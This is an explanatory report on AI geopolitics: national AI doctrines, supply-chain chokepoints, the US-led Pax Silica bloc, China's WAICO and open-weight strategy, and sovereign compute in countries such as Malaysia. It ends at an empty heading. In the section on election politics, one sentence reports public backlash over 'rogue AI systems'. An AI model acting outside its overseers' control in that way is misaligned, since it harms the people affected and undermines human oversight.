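# A multipolar AI world and how power politics shapes national AI doctrine

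## What AI poles, hubs, blocs and doctrines are

A multipolar AI world is one in which several states, rather than one or two, can build and run advanced artificial intelligence on their own terms. Governments, companies and scholars disagree about whether such a world is coming and whether it is desirable. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many chips a country has, but much of it arises because people use the same terms differently. A minister who promises to make the country "an AI power" may mean that it will host data centres, that it will train its own models, or that nobody abroad will be able to switch its AI off. A country can host many data centres and still depend on foreign suppliers for every chip and model inside them.

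### Poles

The word "pole" comes from international-relations theory, where polarity means the distribution of capabilities among states or, more simply, the number of great powers. A system with one great power is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with three or more is multipolar. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that because no authority stands above states to protect them, each must provide its own security, and how it does so depends on the number of great powers. With more than two, states rely on alliances as well as their own strength.

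Waltz also considered nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest change in history at the level of individual states, but held that they had left the structure of international politics unchanged. On that reasoning, a powerful technology makes the world multipolar only if it changes how many states rank as great powers. "AI pole" is a looser term because it refers to power in a single technology, so a state could in principle be an AI pole without being a great power in Waltz's sense.

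A pole is a state, or a tightly bound group of states, strong enough that no other can dictate its choices. For AI, this suggests three requirements. The state must be able to train frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time, run them at the scale its economy and armed forces need, and keep doing both after another state has tried to cut it off. The third is by far the hardest. A state could meet it by making everything at home, which no state does, or by holding something that the state cutting it off cannot do without. Poles can therefore depend on one another, but a state is not a pole if the dependence runs only one way.

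### The AI stack and its chokepoints

To see who depends on whom in AI, one has to look at its parts. People in the industry call these parts a "stack", often described as having five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure (mainly data centres and networks), models and applications. An analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) would add data, talent, capital, research, governance and security. Some layers have many suppliers, while others contain a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that they can cut everyone else off.

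Most of the chokepoints are in the chip supply chain. American companies dominate chip design, and their engineers use specialised software from Cadence and Synopsys, which are also American. Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds machines that use it. According to an undated overview by MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. The same overview lists only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as able to make the most advanced chips at scale, with TSMC alone making 90 percent of them.

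An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The three companies that make this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix, the leader, has reportedly sold its entire 2026 output, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base, and TSMC is again the critical supplier for this step.

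The main bottleneck among these steps changes from year to year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processors, so processors were not the scarce part. TSMC then added packaging capacity, and memory became the tighter constraint, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. A government that had spent the preceding years building only a processor factory would still have been short of AI chips.

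The leading countries vary widely across the other layers. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, names the countries with the most leverage at each level of the stack. China dominates the processing and refining of critical minerals and the mining of rare earths. Australia and Chile are strong in lithium, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in cobalt. American companies lead in cloud computing, though Chinese platforms are strong at home. Frontier training happens in the United States and China. Applications have no comparable chokepoint. Dependence can run both ways, since the United States leads in chip design but needs minerals that China, its main rival, refines.

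Holding a chokepoint does not make a country a pole. The Netherlands has the tightest one of all, and nobody thinks it could train and run frontier models alone. Counting the layers a country leads does not settle which countries are poles either. Tanner and colleagues sorted countries this way, which puts the European Union in the top group with the United States and China and leaves Taiwan among the specialists. But a count treats every layer as equally hard to replace, and without Taiwan's factories most of the other layers would have little hardware to run on. The count also depends on how the layers are defined. Compute hardware is the only layer in which Tanner and colleagues say the EU does not lead, although they list the Netherlands among the countries with leverage there.

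### Hubs

An AI hub is a place where compute (the computing power for training and running models), models, talent and capital gather. Malaysia is a hub but far from being a pole. AMRO, a research office that monitors Asian economies, estimates that the country had about 0.9 to 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects it to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by 2029 (*Data Center Boom in Malaysia*, 2026). The state of Johor, next to Singapore, had almost none in 2020. Its live capacity has since reached 1,110 megawatts, nearly equal to Singapore's 1,118, according to figures in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*.

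Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, proposed asking three things about a country's compute: how much of it stands on the country's territory, what nationality its owners have, and what nationality the companies behind the chips have. Malaysia does well on territory and badly on the other two. All the hyperscalers there (the very large cloud companies) are foreign-owned, as ISIS Malaysia's *AI and climate considerations* (2026) points out, and the same paper, from a Kuala Lumpur think tank, sees no possibility of reducing the reliance on foreign advanced chips. The money follows a similar pattern. AMRO estimates that only around 30 percent of the value added from building the centres stays in Malaysia, mostly through construction. (For running them the share is about 70 percent, because the rent and the electricity are local.)

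There are exceptions. The Malaysian company YTL Power built a large data centre in Johor with Nvidia, and Malaysia has its own language model, ILMU. But Converge Digest's *Malaysia Accelerates AI Sovereignty with 600MW Data Center* reports that the YTL centre runs on Nvidia systems, so local ownership does not reduce the dependence on American chips.

Malaysia has some power here, mostly the power to refuse. In the middle of 2024, around 30 percent of applications for data centres in Johor failed, largely because the operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. A government with authority over land, water and electricity can stop a data centre, but it cannot replace the chips if Washington stops licensing them.

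Malaysia is a clear case, and not an unusual one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing power. The estimate is rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers could not identify the operators for 36 percent of the value. Any American companies among those unknown operators would raise the 48 percent figure. An operator's nationality matters because a government can give orders to its own companies abroad, so a data centre may be subject to two governments.

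### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to run the AI it depends on under its own law and without another state's permission. It differs from self-sufficiency, which would mean making the whole stack at home. Tanner and colleagues concluded that full-stack sovereignty is "structurally infeasible for almost any country", because the chokepoints lie in too many places and the key inputs get much cheaper at large scale. They recommend "managed interdependence" instead, in which a state identifies what it depends on at each layer, spreads purchases over several suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC, which all sell layers that other countries import, donate to Brookings. Brookings says donations do not influence its findings, and the concentration of suppliers is easy to check independently.

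CSET reaches a similar conclusion by looking at particular countries, and describes what they have as "partial sovereignty". France has its own model developer, Mistral, but it relies on American chips. India builds models for its own languages but rents much of its cloud computing from American companies. Evidence from the AI stack suggests that even the United States and China lack full sovereignty.

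Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the trade-off into a small mathematical model. A planner divides a budget between data, compute, models and norms, and also chooses a degree of openness $O$, from 0 (isolation) to 1. Openness brings benefits $g\ln(1+kO)$, which level off, and exposure to foreign pressure $pO$, which does not. If $\alpha$ is the weight the planner gives to sovereignty and $\lambda$ the aversion to risk, it pays to keep opening up until

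$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,gk}{1+kO}=\lambda p.$$

Complete isolation is the best choice only if $(1-\alpha)gk\le\lambda p$, that is, if even the first small step towards openness brings no net benefit. This result states the argument more than it provides evidence for it, because it follows from the curves the authors chose. The model also measures compute by money spent, so imported chips raise a country's sovereignty score as much as domestic chips of the same price.

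AI sovereignty may have several dimensions, so a country can gain in one while losing in another. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, uses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between independence from outside authority, the capacity to carry out one's own laws, and control over what crosses one's borders. Malaysia hosts both Amazon's and Alibaba's data centres. This gives it an alternative if either superpower threatens to cut it off, which increases its control over its borders. It also exposes data on Malaysian soil to American and Chinese laws that follow the provider wherever it operates, which reduces its independence. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act makes nearly the opposite trade-off. It would keep foreign providers away from sensitive work, but raise costs and, for a while, weaken services.

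### Blocs

A bloc is a group of states with shared terms of access to AI technology or shared rules for it. The two most important at the end of 2026 are Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated. A bloc becomes a pole only if its members are bound so tightly that an outsider cannot split them off one at a time. States can also hedge, which means keeping ties with rival blocs to avoid depending on either, as Malaysia does with its two sets of cloud services.

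### Doctrine

An AI doctrine is a state's settled view of what AI is for, whom the state competes with, what it will share and how its forces may use AI. No single document contains it, and the word "doctrine" is used for at least three different things. The first is a published strategy, such as the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which a state tells the public and other governments what it intends. The second is military doctrine in the strict sense, which is an armed force's guidance to its own members on how to fight. The third is the policy a state actually follows in granting licences, spending money and enforcing rules.

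A government's stated AI policy can differ from what it does. In February 2026 Malaysia's government announced that it would admit only data centres for AI. But the think tank ISIS Malaysia found that operators cannot verify what their tenants run, so officials can only inspect the hardware and guess how it is used. When words and conduct conflict, conduct is usually the better guide to doctrine, though one decision proves little. For example, the Biden administration issued worldwide rules on access to AI chips in January 2025 and its successor revoked them in May, so neither decision alone shows a settled American view.

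The British technology investor Ian Hogarth made an early prediction about national AI doctrines in *AI Nationalism* (2018). He expected progress in machine learning to unsettle economies, armies and science so badly that AI would become the most important area of government policy. He listed nine things governments could do, from funding research to blocking foreign takeovers to nationalising companies, and expected them to move towards the more drastic options. The American government took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, which broadly fits his forecast.

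Two things in the essay have aged less well. The nine measures omit export controls (laws requiring a licence to sell listed goods abroad), which have become a central instrument of American policy. Hogarth also thought compute was cheap enough relative to government budgets that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory compete head to head with the United States and China, but compute has turned out to depend on access as well as money. He predicted nationalism but did not welcome it. He wanted AI to become a global public good, and thought this more likely if smaller countries first grew strong enough to bargain.

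### Chronology

- March 2017: Canada announces the first national AI strategy.
- July 2017: China publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- March 2018: France announces its AI plan.
- April 2018: Britain announces its AI plan, and the European Commission sets an investment goal of €20 billion.
- February 2019: The United States launches its first national AI initiative by executive order.
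- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion.
- May 2025: The Trump administration revokes the framework.
- July 2025: The United States publishes its AI Action Plan and orders a programme to export American AI.
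- December 2025: The United States and its partners begin Pax Silica.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- July 2026: China and other founding members establish WAICO in Shanghai.

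## The American position: the world should run on US-led technology

The United States government wants American companies to build the best AI systems, friendly countries to build on those systems, and China to stay behind. It does not want a multipolar AI world. Officials and members of Congress almost all agree that the United States should lead, but they disagree about how much American technology to sell China.

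President Trump put the case briefly in September 2026, insisting that "whoever wins AI, wins", as ABC News reported in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). The more detailed argument comes mostly from Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, who runs the American effort to organise other countries around AI.

### Why American officials want to lead

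In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg argued that the United States has to win in three areas at once: making the best technology, making American-led systems "the global default", and securing the supply chains both depend on. Each is worth much less without the others. A country with the best models gains little influence if everyone else builds on a rival's, and it can lose its lead if the rival can cut off its supply of minerals or chips.

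The AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global technical standards and collect most of the economic gains. On the military side, officials tend to assert that the US must lead without explaining why. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said after a White House lunch with technology executives that they had agreed leadership in AI was "the most important thing for national security", according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Several of the guests run companies that would provide that leadership, so their agreement is weak evidence.

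Helberg went further, telling a Congressional committee that he had come to talk about "survival" and that the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them, New India Abroad reported. He held a version of this view before he took office. His 2021 book *The Wires of War* separates a "front end" of technological conflict (online information and disinformation) from a "back end" (chips, computing power and supply chains). Bean notes in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* that Helberg already saw the contest with China over the back end as the one that would shape geopolitics.

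The worry about dependence is well founded, since China dominates the refining of critical minerals and restricted rare earth exports in 2025 during a trade dispute with the United States. The talk of winning is less well founded, because it is unclear what would count as winning. If a rival can catch up within months, the value of a lead depends on what the leading country can do before then.

### From the Action Plan to "super intelligence"

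The AI Action Plan contains more than 90 federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under the third, the administration promised to export American AI, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American-led alliance. It also promised to tighten controls on what reaches rivals and to press allies to adopt the same controls. At home, the plan focused mostly on deregulation. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House later described it as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership.

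On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an executive order to promote AI exports. Its stated purpose, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), is to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide" and to secure "continued technological dominance". Trump directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for sale abroad, each containing chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, and the government can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Packages serve that purpose better than chips alone because a country that buys only American chips can run Chinese open-weight models on them.

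The National Security Strategy of late 2025 made this commercial aim a national interest, stating that the administration wants American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to lead the world. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis, reads the strategy as treating a fragmented Europe as easier for Washington to manage. ASML gives Europe a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, but Elcano argues that Europe has less bargaining power without a common semiconductor policy.

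Security concerns became more prominent in 2026. In a June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credited the American lead to talent and light regulation, but acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order uses the term for whatever American law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, although elsewhere it means AI far more capable than people. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

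Federal agencies have adopted the term "super intelligence" unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the State Department's page on Pax Silica calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The change matters mainly to readers of American diplomatic documents, where "super intelligence" now usually means ordinary AI.

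In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump asked the group to keep America ahead and to protect the interests of Americans, two goals that can conflict.

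The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it first commissioned a report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches and other incidents. The members discussed no new laws or rules, and the accord that AI executives had signed with Trump the month before was voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". The administration was asking companies for more information while still treating regulation as a threat to the US lead.

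Voters may not accept that for long. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported just before the midterm elections that the best-known political fund opposing AI regulation had received no new donations in the previous quarter. They attributed its troubles partly to a backlash against recent incidents with rogue AI systems.

### Selling or withholding

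The policies of supplying friends and denying rivals conflict when the customer is China, or a friendly country from which China might obtain the goods, but are otherwise compatible.

The argument for selling American chips widely is that a country that builds on them for long enough will find it expensive to switch, because developers write software for the chips they have and moving it to another maker's chips takes time and money. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Sales also help pay for the next generation of American chips, whereas a ban gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a large home market with less competition. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, makes similar arguments and would earn a great deal if they prevailed.

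Supporters of export controls point out that chips sold to make a rival dependent can also train its models. In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, said he expected a bipolar world if China could get millions of chips. If it could not, he expected only the United States and its allies to have the most powerful models, at least for a while. He thought even a temporary lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it too has an interest in the policy.

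Neither camp has won outright. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. That same week, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain. Two months earlier the Senate had passed a defence bill with a provision requiring chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the final text.

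The dispute depends largely on timing. Selling chips to China makes sense if it will stay dependent on them for many years, while withholding them makes sense if a few years' advantage in computing power is enough to decide the contest. China's long effort to replace foreign chips weakens the case for selling, because a country already working to replace them is unlikely to stay dependent. Those who favor withholding have to explain how a short lead becomes permanent, and their policy works only if the chips don't reach China anyway. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, describes growing concern in Washington about China's efforts to obtain advanced AI technology, including Nvidia's best chips.

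Supporters of selling advanced chips to friendly countries have largely won the debate. The Biden administration's worldwide chip rules would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration revoked them partly because they would have given dozens of friendly countries second-tier status.

### Pax Silica

After dropping the tiers, the administration still needed a way to decide which countries count as friends, and Pax Silica is its main answer. The State Department launched the initiative in December 2025 to bring together trusted partners across the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and shipping. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) calls it novel, though not the first attempt to compete with China in this way.

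Accounts of Pax Silica's founding differ. Elcano lists nine founders, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, with Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD as guests, while the Atlantic Council counts eleven signatories. Some of Elcano's founders probably attended without signing, since the Emirates signed in January 2026 and the Netherlands only in June. Qatar joined in January and India in February. A second summit in June added Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU, bringing the total to 24 signatories according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* instead counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

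Members of Pax Silica take on few obligations. They sign a declaration, which NE Global reprinted in *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, affirming a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. The declaration also refers to Trump's call for a new kind of economic diplomacy, led by the United States and built on alliances that spread "trusted technology". A government that signs therefore accepts American leadership in words, but not in any way a court could enforce. Critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and they find it odd that Canada and Mexico are missing. Bean reports these complaints but still thinks the group is better placed than the alternatives.

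Members also join for their own reasons. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the EU's signing as a way to make silicon supply chains more secure and open opportunities for European business, aims that Europe can pursue without wanting an American-run world.

The San Francisco Declaration, signed on 15 November 2026 at a retreat that Helberg convened, is more specific. The ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software, materials and manufacturing knowledge that could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage.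 Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and the digital systems that run them. Open Magazine reported Helberg's explanation that one country may design a chip, another may supply the equipment for making it, and a third may handle the shipping.

The signatories proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI across the economy
- cooperation on supply chains
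- secure hubs for those supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI itself

They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), so any restrictions will have to come from each country's own law. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign soon afterwards. The first ten signatories were fewer than half of Pax Silica's members. In June, 35 economies had signed a much looser statement on AI opportunity, so fewer governments have been willing to sign as the promises have become more definite.

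The public money on offer so far is modest. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund, less than the price of two of ASML's most advanced lithography machines. It also offered up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would start in Panama, although the public listing for the grant showed total funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of either sum the government had spent. The State Department hopes that private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add to the fund. The money that attracts countries to American AI is mostly private anyway. Kazakhstan, for instance, signed an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion.

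### The "competing vision" condition

Kazakhstan also tests how exclusive Pax Silica is. Its AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join the group. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's WAICO. By October the State Department had responded to such dual membership, telling reporters that countries cannot be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence".

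Since the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, a competing vision under this condition could be almost any AI initiative that China leads, including one about technical standards or training for officials. But the word "substantively" leaves room for leniency. A member could probably send a junior diplomat to Shanghai twice a year without breaking the condition, but probably couldn't share chipmaking knowledge there. Most cases will be somewhere in between, and the State Department can decide them as it likes.

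Opponents of conditional access argue that it defeats its own purpose, because threatening to cut customers off gives them a reason to find a second supplier. "Everyone is hedging", Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, told reporters. She said Kazakhstan does not want a "binary choice". The country has both American and Chinese money to consider, and local officials put Chinese direct investment there at a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

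The administration denies that it is forcing a split. When Pax Silica began, the State Department said the group was "not about isolating others", in a statement carried by LatestLY. Helberg presents the group as protection from coercion by others. As India joined, he described friends and allies facing daily "economic coercion and blackmail", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. There is also a reasonable security argument for some condition on membership, because partners will hesitate to share sensitive technology if any member can take it to a rival. That argument is good for chips and factory designs but much weaker for a body that discusses rules.

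Kazakhstan shows that members hedge, but not that the condition causes them to. It joined both groups months before the State Department issued the warning, and its position between Russia and China would give it reasons to hedge whatever Washington said. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes the difference in tone between the two powers to the fact that Washington already has a network of allies, while Beijing has to court countries to build one. If he is right, the United States can lose some peripheral partners without serious harm. The condition would do far more damage if it made Germany or South Korea look for alternatives, because the supply chain depends on countries like those.

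Hedging countries can hardly miss the awkwardness in the American case. Helberg objects to rivals who use dependency as "a leash", while Lutnick hoped to make customers addicted and the export order is meant to secure dominance. The best answer is that close partners depend on each other. The United States needs Dutch lithography and South Korean memory as much as those countries need American designs, but a member that controls no chokepoint has no such assurance.

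### Who bears the costs in the Philippines

The Philippine government has agreed to develop an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, as part of Pax Silica. The hub would cover roughly 3,000 football fields and, by official estimates, use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 600,000 people at 150 litres each. More than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Farmers, students and activists say the hub could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people and strain water and electricity supplies that are already short.

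American cities have similar worries. San Francisco and Oakland approved temporary bans on new data centres in October, and Oakland has since extended its ban through October 2027. These bans make it harder to dismiss the Philippine protesters as opponents of progress or of the United States. The protesters can also fairly ask why their district should accept what two wealthy Californian cities have put on hold.

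The State Department's general answer is that Pax Silica responds to demand from partner governments, and the San Francisco signatories spoke of "mutually beneficial access" to new technology. Countries that join can expect manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chain. These benefits may well be real, but a national government can receive them while a farming district loses its water. In Malaysia, most of the value added from building data centres goes abroad while most of the value added from running them stays, which gives some guide to the likely balance. A hub with factories might employ more people than Malaysia's data centres do. The Philippines, which was not among the ten governments that signed in San Francisco, had agreed to host a hub before it joined the countries that proposed a working group on how to secure such places.

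## The Chinese position: no country should hold a monopoly

The Chinese government holds that AI is a shared good, that every state has an equal right to develop it, and that American controls on chips and models are an attempt at monopoly. It says it wants a multipolar order. It has also spent almost a decade trying to end China's dependence on foreign technology, and the main doubt about its position is whether it wants the same independence for other countries.

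### The argument in Chinese terms

Xi Jinping said in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at the first World AI Conference he attended in person, that AI "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). His position has merit because models learn from text by people all over the world and run on hardware that no country makes alone, so it is hard to see why one government should decide who may use them.

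Xi also warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". He had opened with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and although he named no past injustices, listeners from countries that industrialised late or under colonial rule could think of their own. If AI matters as much as those inventions did, a country that cannot get it now may stay poor for generations.

Xi answered Washington on security by asking governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) notes that this is an old Chinese complaint. It has some merit, because almost any advance in AI has some military use, and a government that treats every such advance by a rival as a threat can justify almost any restriction.

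American officials have made the charge of monopoly easier to believe by speaking openly of dominance and of getting Chinese developers addicted to American chips. But the charge fits the export controls better than Pax Silica, whose members include countries that control chokepoints of their own.

Chinese official media attack Pax Silica in much the same terms. Ten days after the San Francisco signing, the newspaper of China's science ministry published a commentary titled *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*. It called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. It also predicted that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and cause the signatories' companies to lose markets, which is close to Nvidia's argument. The declaration does not itself restrict any trade, so "blockading" is too strong a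 word. The commentary is a newspaper's opinion and does not commit the Chinese government to any response.

Chinese diplomats call their goal an "equal and orderly multipolar world". In AI, they promise every state a right to develop the technology and a say in its rules, but they do not promise that many states will be able to train frontier models or withstand being cut off, which being a pole requires. A hundred countries could run Chinese models and sit on Chinese-sponsored councils, and the world could still have only two AI poles.

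### From catching up to governing

The doctrine began as a plan to catch up. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called AI a new focus of international competition. It aimed for China to match the world's advanced level by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the value of the core AI industry of 400 billion yuan in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, three times the target for that year. The comparison is loose because officials have some freedom in deciding which companies count as "core".

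The claim about every country's rights became prominent later. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The initiative states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercion that disrupt supply chains, and supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI.

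In 2024 China won consensus in the UN General Assembly for a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and followed it with its own action plan. In July 2025, three days after the United States published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed the organisation that became WAICO.

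The timing suggests that American controls led China to turn a national complaint into a general principle. That is a reason to be wary of China's motive, but a country that has just lost access to something may also be the first to notice that one supplier controls it.

At home, the most important recent document is the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which calls for AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants use of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In its recommendations for the current Five-Year Plan, the fifteenth (2026–2030), the Communist Party called for AI Plus across the economy and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and several other technologies that China has had to import.

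### How self-reliance and fast adoption fit together

Chinese planners are betting that making chips at home and putting AI into every factory will reinforce each other over the long run. In the short run the two goals conflict, because a company that wants the best AI quickly would buy the best chips, which are American.

Chinese chipmakers need customers while their products are still worse than Nvidia's. A national drive to use AI creates demand, especially from state-owned companies and local governments, which officials can steer towards domestic suppliers. The sales pay for better chips, and engineers who have to run models on Chinese hardware write the software it lacks. Many uses of AI in factories and hospitals do not need a frontier model. If Washington tightens export controls again, the systems already installed keep running.

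This approach also suits China because it has far less private capital than the United States, which gives it good reason to compete on use and cost. In *Sovereignty by Download*, an essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Rohozinski cites estimates that private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures exclude government money, which matters more in China.

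Ending its dependence on American chips slows China's progress at the frontier. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The order makes sense only if Beijing cares more about ending that dependence than about a year or two of better hardware.

### Why Beijing encourages open-weight models

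Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The companies have their own commercial reasons for doing this. A little-known developer can win foreign users without first persuading them to send their data to a Chinese server, and it needs fewer chips because users supply the hardware.

The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI for years. Open source was one of the basic principles of the 2017 plan, and the State Council's AI Plus policy encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and staff evaluations. Free models help AI Plus because a provincial hospital, for example, can adapt one without paying for a licence. Chinese chipmakers can also optimise their hardware for these models.

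Open weights are the most persuasive part of the Chinese offer abroad. As Rohozinski describes it, China advises other countries to build their own systems on Chinese weights, in their own jurisdiction, rather than trust American companies whose terms a president can change. His best example is AfriqueQwen-14B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that researchers at McGill University in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages. They did not need approval from Beijing, and nobody there can switch the model off.

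Rohozinski goes further and argues that every tightening of American chip controls strengthens the case for Chinese models. That is plausible, but his main evidence is the spread of cryptocurrency in countries that Western banks serve badly, which is more an analogy than a test of his claim. Countries that download a model instead of relying on a foreign provider also still depend on foreign hardware, because the largest open models need racks of expensive chips, and for most countries those chips are still American.

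A different dependence may replace it. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists hosted by DigiChina at Stanford, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of these models as a rare chance for Beijing to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". A country can keep the weights it has downloaded, but it has no right to the next version. Because models go out of date within a year, this seriously limits the independence that open weights bring.

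### Signs of limits in 2026

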